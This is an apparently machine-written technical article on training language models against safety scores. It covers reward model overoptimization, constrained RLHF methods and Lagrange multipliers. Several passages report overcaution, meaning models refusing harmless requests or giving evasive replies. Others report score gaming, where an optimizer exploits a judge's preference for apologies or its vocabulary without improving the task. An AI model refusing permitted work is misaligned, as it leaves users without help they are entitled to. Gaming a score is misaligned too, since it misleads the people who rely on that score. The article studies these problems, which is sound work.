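# Targeting a threshold on a safety score instead of maximizing it

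## Safety scores, and what goes wrong when they are maximized

A safety score is a number that a learned model, a judge or a test gives to the output of an AI system, with higher values meaning safer output. Developers use such scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The most direct method is to maximize the score. The alternative is to set a threshold that the score must reach and direct the remaining effort to something else, usually helpfulness. The choice matters because the score is only a proxy for true safety, and it can keep rising without the output becoming safer.

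### From comparisons to a score

Most learned scores start from people comparing responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and developers then fit a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic did this for an early assistant. The reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), and the difference between them predicts how often people will prefer A:

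$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the model until these predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. When one response scores one point higher than another, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that an annotator will prefer it. With a three-point lead, the chance is 95 percent. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A requirement such as "at least 2" therefore has no meaning until someone sets the zero point.

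A cost model scores how harmful a response is, so it is a safety score with its sign reversed. It can be trained so that zero marks the learned border between safe and unsafe responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asked how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. Annotators also labeled every response safe or unsafe, and "safe" required that it pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The cost model was trained to give the more harmful response in each pair a higher score, and to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

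### How training raises the score

Reinforcement learning then trains a model to score higher. The model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible response. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores that response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Bai and colleagues ran this loop over roughly half a million prompts. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

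The usual brake on reinforcement learning is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. For a response y to a prompt x, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start pays a penalty of 2.3β. The reason for the brake is that the reward model has seen responses like those of the starting model and is less reliable on anything very different. In practice the penalty can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 while the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the whole penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be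 unnecessary.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where doing so improves what it stands for. Measuring overoptimization directly requires human judgments at every stage of training, which is slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the humans. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the ground truth and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking its proxy and gold scores.

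The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with coefficients a and b that depended on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula the peak comes at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance (four times the KL divergence) the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more labels improved the gold score and reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

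Two mechanisms account for the curve. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, optimization partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. When the scores are normally distributed, this noise never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

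The KL penalty did little to change this pattern. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) eliminated the decline with a KL penalty alone, but at a strength of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When they combined five reward models conservatively, for instance by always taking the lowest score, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

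Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how far fresh data can postpone the peak. They repeated the cycle four times, each time collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The improvement flattened out after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every design they tried.

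In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. For a given M, the gain therefore stops growing once K exceeds about log M. They checked the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score followed √log M closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were indistinguishable, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. Under either fit, the score rises slowly with more data; going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40 percent.

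All of these experiments concerned general preference for one response over another, and used a model in place of human judgment. The evidence on safety scores is less exact, and much of it consists of observed behavior.

### What too much safety score looks like

The Anthropic assistant is the best documented case. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the reward model's training data, where examples were scarce, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. High harmlessness scores were easy to get, because a reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on a harmful request, and recognizing harmful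 requests takes less skill than being helpful. The data did little to correct this. Annotators had picked the more harmful response of each pair, so the model learned what to avoid but very little about what a good answer to a dangerous question looks like.

The follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced the human harmlessness labels with comparisons made by an AI model according to written principles. Models trained this way for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The paper also contains a curve for safety similar to the one from Gao and colleagues. Late in training, human raters judged assistants trained on the older human labels to be less and less harmless, probably because they were growing more evasive. However, these raters had new instructions to prefer a thoughtful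 reply to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the reward model had learned from people who simply chose the more harmless reply. Part of the decline therefore reflects the change in standard.

The most common symptom is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A score that counts only harmful answers doesn't measure this, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In one test in *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised a model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0 to 78.5 percent and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2 to 24.0 percent. Often a single word triggers the refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming out of context but routine in database programming.

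*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech, and answered a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish with a statement about discrimination. The rate of over-refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 percent and had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (r = −0.03). Airavata refused the most harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 11.70 percent of toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures. These results show that a model can refuse often without being much safer. Because they compare models with different training, they cannot show what happens inside one model as the pressure for safety increases.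 The *PsychoSafe* figures are more relevant to that question.

A response can also score higher without being any safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 AI judges on pairs of responses that were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the paper's example, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" precedes the same set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. Nine judges favored the apologetic version, GPT-4 Turbo almost every time, while one was close to neutral and one leaned the other way. When the judges compared responses from two different models, which is closer to normal use, the apology had a much smaller effect, shifting the results by up to 15 percentage points. The judges are models from 2023 and 2024. The study shows that they had a flaw an optimizer could exploit, but it did not involve training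 a model against them.

Optimizers do find such flaws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from outside safety in which automatically revising a prompt raised the pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The judge's preferred vocabulary had been copied into the prompt, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

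### A level instead of a maximum

If the trouble comes from pushing the score too high, an obvious remedy is to stop asking for more of it. Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid over-optimizing for harmlessness, and so made helpfulness the objective and safety a condition. In terms of a safety score S, a helpfulness score R and a threshold τ, the problem is

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[S] \ge \tau$$

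where 𝔼 stands for the average over prompts and responses. Below the threshold, safety takes priority; above it, a higher safety score earns nothing. Training typically enforces the condition through a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the constraint. Writing the condition down does not guarantee that the finished model meets it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out about the method of Dai and colleagues.

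A threshold can be a floor, a ceiling, or a target. The score must be at or above a floor, at or below a ceiling, or equal to a target. In a cost model, higher cost means lower safety, so a ceiling on cost is a floor on safety.

A floor on the safety score does not stop it from rising further. Consider three hypothetical policies: one with helpfulness 5 and safety 1, one with 4 and 2, and one with 2 and 4. Maximizing safety selects the third. Maximizing helpfulness with a safety floor of 2 selects the second, which is exactly at the floor because raising safety lowers helpfulness in this example. But suppose the most helpful policy available has a safety score of 6, perhaps because the helpfulness model also rewards a cautious tone. The floor then has no effect, and the safety score can rise into the range where it no longer measures safety well. Only a ceiling or a target would prevent this.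 A safety floor also does not protect the helpfulness score, which training still maximizes and which is just as open to overoptimization.

Whether a threshold improves on a maximum therefore depends on where the threshold is set and whether a system that only has to meet it games the score less. A threshold set too low permits harm, and one set too high brings back the needless refusals. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had built the gold model themselves, but a developer with only the proxy cannot use it to locate the peak. Requiring a system only to meet a threshold puts less pressure on the score's flaws than maximizing the score does. However, putting an apology at the top of a harmful answer may be the easiest way to reach the threshold, and an optimizer that has to reach it only once does not need to find a more honest way.

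## How training enforces a threshold

Maximizing helpfulness within a threshold on safety is a case of an older problem in reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models a series of decisions. At each step a policy chooses an action, the action earns a reward, and the situation (the state) changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold:

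$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here J_R(π) is the policy π's average total reward, J_Cᵢ(π) is its average total for cost i, and bᵢ is the upper limit on that average. Reward models and cost models usually score only complete responses, so for a chatbot J_R and J_C are the mean reward and mean cost over prompts and responses.

The following example is small enough to solve by hand. A prompt has three possible responses:

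| Response | Reward (helpfulness) | Cost (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Careful answer | 2 | −1 |
| Unsafe answer | 3 | +3 |

Maximizing reward alone selects the unsafe answer. The simplest correction is to choose a weight w and maximize R − wC. The refusal then scores 4w, the careful answer 2 + w and the unsafe answer 3 − 3w. The unsafe answer scores highest when w is below 1/4, the careful answer when w is between 1/4 and 2/3, and the refusal when w is above 2/3. Each weight therefore selects a single response, except at 1/4 and 2/3, where two responses tie. The developer also has little control over the mean cost, which jumps from 3 to −1 to −4 as w increases.

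A threshold controls the mean cost directly. Suppose the mean cost must be at most 0. If a policy gives the unsafe answer with probability p and the careful answer otherwise, its mean cost is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which reaches 0 at p = 1/4. The best policy therefore gives the careful answer 75 percent of the time and the unsafe answer 25 percent of the time, for a mean reward of 2.25. Mixing unsafe answers with refusals could also meet the threshold, but with a mean reward of 1.71. A quarter of the responses are unsafe because the threshold applies to the average cost, so the careful answers can offset them. If the mean cost must be at most −1, the best policy always gives the careful answer, for a mean reward of 2.

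### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximizing L is the same as maximizing R − λC, because the term λb does not depend on the policy.

A policy that meets the threshold has J_C − b ≤ 0, so its L is at least its reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any such policy. In the example with b = 0, this bound is the largest of 4λ, 2 + λ and 3 − 3λ. The bound is 3 at λ = 0, falls to its minimum of 2.25 at λ = 1/4 and then rises. This minimum equals the reward of the 75/25 mixture, so that mixture maximizes R − λC at λ = 1/4.

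A constrained optimum also solves a weighted problem with the right weight. This can be seen on a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one, where each response is a point. Mixtures of the three responses fill the triangle between the points, and the best policy for any threshold lies on its upper edge. That edge rises with slope 2/3 from the refusal to the careful answer, and with slope 1/4 from there to the unsafe answer. Maximizing R − wC means finding a point where a line of slope w touches the triangle from above, and every point on the upper edge has such a line. The same argument works for any number of responses, provided that the policy can be any mixture of them and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the threshold. This last requirement is called Slater's condition.

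The reverse is not always true. At a weight of 1/4, the pure unsafe answer scores 2.25 as well, so the weight alone does not identify the policy that meets the threshold. Adding a KL penalty removes the tie. For each λ there is then a single best policy,

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time and β is 0.5, a multiplier of about 1/3 brings the mean cost to 0, with 8 percent refusals, 61 percent careful answers and 31 percent unsafe ones.

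The multiplier is also the price of a stricter threshold. Without the KL penalty, tightening the threshold from 0 to −0.1 reduces the share of unsafe answers from 25 to 22.5 percent and the mean reward from 2.25 to 2.225. The loss is 0.025, or 1/4 per unit of cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, accordingly describe the multiplier as a shadow price for harmfulness. The price rises as the threshold becomes stricter:

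| Threshold on mean cost | Best policy | Mean reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Unsafe answer only | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 75% careful, 25% unsafe | 2.25 | 1/4 |
| −1 | Careful answer only | 2 | 1/4 to 2/3 |
| −2 | 67% careful, 33% refusal | 1.33 | 2/3 |

A threshold above 3 doesn't reduce helpfulness because the most helpful policy already meets it. At a threshold of −1, loosening by one unit raises helpfulness by 1/4 of a point, while tightening by one unit lowers it by 2/3 of a point. No policy can meet a threshold below −4.

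### One round of training

A real language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute the right multiplier by hand. Training therefore alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, an approach known as a primal-dual method. In the version that Dai and colleagues introduced for language models, called Safe RLHF, a round has four steps:

1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
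2. The reward model and the cost model score every response. A moving average of the costs serves as the estimate of J_C.
3. The training algorithm makes responses with a high value of (R − λC)/(1 + λ) more probable and the others less probable. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier.
4. The multiplier changes according to the violation, with α as the step size:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \,\big(J_C - b\big)$$

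Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Step 3 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. A KL penalty also applies, and its strength does not depend on λ.

In the three-response example with a threshold of 0, if the policy gives careful and unsafe answers equally often and the multiplier λ is 0.2, the mean reward is 2.5 and the mean cost is 1. The unsafe answer scores 2.4 and the careful answer 2.2, so the policy update makes unsafe answers even more common. However, because the mean cost is above the threshold, the multiplier rises, to 0.221 if α is 0.5. After more rounds it passes 1/4, the careful answer scores higher, and the mean cost begins to fall. Once the mean cost is below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

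### Safe RLHF in practice

Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, remains the usual point of comparison for later methods. It had annotators label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which made them more consistent. They agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7 percent when they had to give a single combined preference.

The cost model's training loss has one term for the comparison and one for each safe/unsafe label. For a pair in which y⁺ is the more harmful response and y⁻ the less harmful one, it is

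$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y^+) - C(y^-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s^+ C(y^+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s^- C(y^-)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for a response that the annotators labeled unsafe and −1 for one they labeled safe. The comparison term leaves the zero point open, and the label terms fix it. Dai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of 0. On test data from the first round, the cost model put 95.6 percent of responses on the correct side of zero. In the second and third rounds, with new data, this fell to about 85 percent, so roughly one response in seven was on the wrong side.

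The original aim was a per-response constraint, with a cost of at most 0 for every response the model might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, the researchers replaced it with an average constraint and added an offset d:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The threshold on the mean cost is therefore −d, and a larger d makes it stricter. The project used d = 0 in its first round and d = 3 in its second and third.

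Each of these three rounds consisted of collecting responses, labeling them, training new reward and cost models, and running the constrained training. The first round started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that followed instructions and often answered harmful requests. Annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the model produced by the third round. In human comparisons, this final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 percent of direct comparisons. During the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training mostly held harmlessness steady and raised the reward, which is what a threshold is meant to do.

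The constraint was only partly responsible for the fall in harmful responses. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model with prompts designed to make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Each round also had fresh labels, newly trained scoring models and different training settings, and the threshold became stricter after the first round. A narrower test used only responses from the first round and trained a model on a single overall preference, without a separate cost. The model's helpfulness rose considerably, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because this test changed both the labels and the constraint, it doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

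The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare the results with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights sacrificed harmlessness, and the three highest sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two more evenly but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

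In theory, one fixed weight should have done as well, because the solution to a constrained problem also solves a weighted one. The best weight may have been between the values they tried, which included nothing between 2 and 5. With a neural network, a changing weight may also produce a different model than a constant weight does. In either case, the experiment supports adjusting the weight automatically over guessing it, but does not rule out that a well-chosen fixed weight would match the result.

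### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier responds to violations only after they have happened, so it tends to overshoot. The three-response example shows this in an extreme form. Suppose the policy switches completely to the highest-scoring response in every round, and the multiplier changes by 0.02 times the violation. At λ = 0.24 the unsafe answer scores highest, the mean cost is 3, and the multiplier rises to 0.30. The careful answer then scores highest for three rounds at a cost of −1 each, while the multiplier falls back to 0.24 and the cycle starts again.

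Averaged over the four rounds, the policy is 75 percent careful and 25 percent unsafe, which is the constrained optimum. But a developer deploys the model from a single round, and that model gives either only careful answers or only unsafe ones. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the standard guarantees for primal-dual methods still apply only to the average over rounds, not to the last model. Averaging the networks' weights would not help, because the resulting network generally does not behave like a mixture of their policies.

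*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) traces the problem to the structure of the updates. In a simplified case where the objective is linear in both the policy and the multiplier, each standard update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the policy and the multiplier affect each other. This factor is always greater than 1, so they spiral away from the solution. A KL penalty stabilizes the policy, but the objective remains linear in the multiplier, and the standard method still has no general guarantee for the last model.

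Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, bases each update on a prediction of the next one. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier responds to 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the current violation gₜ, where gₜ₋₁ is the previous violation. If the violation has just fallen from 2 to 1, the corrected value is 0 and the multiplier stops rising, whereas the standard method would keep raising it. Li and colleagues proved that, with exact calculations and a policy that can be any distribution, the distance from the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network with noisy estimates, the last model ends up within a distance of the optimum that depends on the size of the errors.

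They first tested the method on one prompt with two responses, where the more helpful response violated the safety requirement and was allowed a probability of at most 30 percent. The standard method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one settled on the solution. They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the threshold and scored higher than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety. But they had deliberately chosen step sizes that would destabilize the standard method. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was at least twelve times as large. The final scores also came from the same two models used in training. The experiment is good evidence that the optimistic method works with large step sizes, but it does not show how much the method improves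 on carefully tuned standard training.

Developers can also avoid oscillation by finding the multiplier before they change the policy. For each λ, the formula for π_λ gives the best policy in terms of the starting model, so samples from the starting model are enough to estimate that policy's mean cost. The mean cost never increases as λ rises, so Chittepu and colleagues find the right λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. They leave the model unchanged and use the score R − λC to choose among its sampled responses. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained with such a multiplier may not reach the policy the formula gives, because the formula assumes the policy can be any distribution, which may not be true of a neural network.

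### Working directly from comparisons

Safe RLHF requires three trained models: one for reward, one for cost and the policy itself. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) reduce this to two. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works because the formula for the best policy can be turned around, so that a policy's probabilities reveal the reward it is optimal for. With a cost as well, the rearranged formula is

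$$C(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant cancels out in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The researchers first train a model with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons and use it to supply the reward term. They then fit a second policy so that the costs in the formula predict which response annotators judged more harmful. The full algorithm also has people label sampled responses from the policy as safe or unsafe, adjusts the multiplier according to the estimated cost, and fits the policy again.

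Du and colleagues prove bounds on both the lost reward and the threshold violation, but the bounds apply to a model that the developer picks at random from all K rounds. In the four-round cycle above, the developer would pick the purely unsafe model a quarter of the time. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√K, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The rest depends on how accurately people can estimate the safety score and how well the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

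Because human labels are expensive to collect during training, most of their experiments used a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the method a weighted objective with no threshold. The resulting models performed well for the computing they required, since nearly all the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, but they scored below the final model of Dai and colleagues on the test prompts from Safe RLHF. An adaptive version adjusted the multiplier using a cost model from Safe RLHF, so it needed a third model. Its multiplier rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell afterward, as the theory predicts.

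Du and colleagues report that less than an hour of this adaptive training clearly improved the model with a fixed multiplier of 2, but their figures make that hard to assess. In their comparison of thresholds, the adaptive model at the chosen threshold of 1.495 scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness. Elsewhere in the paper, the model with a fixed multiplier of 3 scores 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness on the same test with the same scoring models. The results were also very sensitive to the threshold. Increasing it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the helpfulness score from −10.0 to −4.3.

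### A penalty that starts at the threshold

An adjustable multiplier is unnecessary if the objective charges only for violations. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - b,\; 0\big)$$

with λ fixed at a high value. In the three-response example with b = 0, any λ above 1/4 makes the 75/25 mixture the best policy. With more unsafe answers, the penalty outweighs the extra reward, and with fewer, the policy gives up reward for nothing. An ordinary weight of 1/2, by contrast, keeps paying for lower cost below the threshold and selects the careful answer alone. The fixed penalty therefore removes the need to find the exact price, because any value above it will do.

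A developer who doesn't know the smallest λ that works can still calculate one that is large enough. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy can gain at most R_max by violating the threshold, and the penalty subtracts λ times the size of the violation. Pandit and colleagues prove that with λ of at least R_max/ε, the best policy violates the threshold by no more than ε. In the example, keeping the violation to 0.1 or less would take a λ of 30 by this rule, far more than the necessary 1/4. The proof covers only the best policy for this objective, which training may not find. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by trial, without using R_max. Their constraint still applies to the average, so "certifiable" does not refer to individual responses.

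They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels, arguing that comparisons distort the scores. A prompt with k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five responses give ten comparisons. As a result, a harmless response that loses several comparisons to even safer ones can score above zero, on the unsafe side. In one of their examples, the cost model from Safe RLHF gave a score of 0.80 to an answer that only advised a novelist to call a locksmith.

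The evidence on this point conflicts. Dai and colleagues tried a safety classifier as the source of the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their combined model. They attributed the difference to the comparisons, which gave training a direction to move in. When Pandit and colleagues applied the Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, it marked only 94 as safe. Their classifier marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. A cost model that strict would make a threshold of 0 much harsher than intended. But this result is hard to reconcile with the cost model's accuracy of about 85 percent on its own test data, and different prompts and standards may explain some of the gap.

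In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59 percent for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The two methods differed in both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Staying within the threshold during training

Primal-dual methods let the policy violate the threshold until the multiplier grows large enough to enforce it. These violations harm nobody if only the cost model scores the responses, but they matter more when people have to judge the responses or when a developer may deploy a model from the middle of training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore require every policy run during training to meet the threshold, a condition they call SafeX-RLHF.

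Their method uses a logarithmic barrier. In terms of cost, it maximizes

$$J_R(\pi) + \eta \log\big(b - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

where b − J_C is the room left below the threshold and η is a small positive number. As the room approaches zero, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so the policy is pushed back before it reaches the threshold. In the three-response example with b = 0 and η = 0.05, the best policy gives 80 percent careful answers and 20 percent unsafe ones. Its mean cost is −0.2 and its mean reward 2.20, compared with 2.25 at the threshold itself.

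The barrier works only if no update jumps across the threshold. The algorithm uses human judgments of whether responses are safe to estimate the margin between the model's safety score and the threshold. It subtracts an allowance for error, then limits each step to using at most half of the remaining margin. To find the direction of each step, it changes the model's parameters slightly at random and has people compare responses from before and after the change. These slightly altered models must also meet the threshold. The guarantee holds with high probability and requires a starting model that already exceeds the threshold by some margin.

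Chen and colleagues compared this barrier method with a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback. In a small artificial problem with three constraints, the primal-dual policy violated constraints in 66.6 percent of rounds, or 68.9 percent with noisier judgments. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, its violation rate was 43.5 percent. The barrier method had no violations in either setting. It raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94.

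The language-model test was very limited because it trained only eight parameters and simulated the human judgments with the scoring models from Safe RLHF. Using real people at scale would be costly. In the worst-case analysis, the number of human judgments grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the remaining gap to the best policy takes at least 256 times as many judgments.

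## Setting the threshold where overoptimization begins

The methods for enforcing a threshold require a level chosen in advance. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed setting it at the value where true performance stops rising with a proxy and begins to fall. They called this value the proxy point and trained a model to raise each proxy to that point and no further.

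This approach is meant for rewards that combine several proxies, such as one score for safety and another for helpfulness. Stopping training early works poorly for these rewards because different proxies stop being useful at different times. Giving each proxy its own threshold avoids this problem. It also keeps training from pushing the helpfulness score as high as it will go, which the usual safety constraint allows because it limits only the safety score.

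The experiments used a small model, everyday conversation and automatic measures of text quality. They included no safety score or human ratings, so they test the mechanism but not its use for safety.

### How to find the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of human conversations. The model read a few lines of a conversation and wrote the next one. Two proxies compared its line with the real next line. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, scores the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

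The ground truth was an average of six other text metrics. Three measured overlap with the human's line, as METEOR does, and three measured variety of wording and length. The researchers picked these metrics so that the average would rise and then fall as either proxy increased. The existence of a peak was therefore not a finding of the experiment.

They found the proxy points in four steps:

1. They trained the model with PPO to maximize one proxy alone, without a KL penalty, and did the same for the other proxy. Each proxy got five runs with different random seeds.
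2. During each run, they recorded both proxies and the evaluation score.
3. They plotted the evaluation score against the proxy that the run was maximizing. Both curves rose and then fell, and the peak of each curve was that proxy's individual proxy point.
4. They pooled the measurements from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxies together, and took its highest point as the joint proxy point.

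The thresholds they used in training were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The fourth step is necessary because training on one proxy usually changes the other as well. Suppose two proxy scores, x and y, both start at 0, and quality falls short of its maximum by (x − 4)² + (y − 4)², so it is highest when both scores are 4. If training on x leaves y at 0, quality peaks at x = 4, the correct threshold. But if y rises by half a point for every point of x, quality peaks at x = 4.8, because just past x = 4 the rise in y improves quality more than the excess x reduces it. If x rises with y at the same rate, a run on y alone also peaks at 4.8, and a developer who combined the two results would set both thresholds too high. In the dialogue experiment, the joint proxy point differed from the individual ones, and training toward it gave better results.

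The fitted surface is the least reliable part of this procedure. Its highest point is a prediction that any given run may not have reached. Each run maximized one proxy, so the measurements provide little evidence about combinations that neither kind of run passed through. The researchers fitted a polynomial of degree 10, which in two variables has 66 coefficients and can easily fit noise. To limit this, they ignored parts of the surface with few measurements nearby, a fix they described as purely heuristic. The approach also scales badly, since a polynomial of the same degree in ten proxies would have 184,756 coefficients.

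### Floors, ceilings and targets in training

A proxy point can serve as a floor, a ceiling or a target. Moskovitz and colleagues tried all three, and added a version that aims for the target without multipliers:

| Method | Main objective | Requirement for each proxy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
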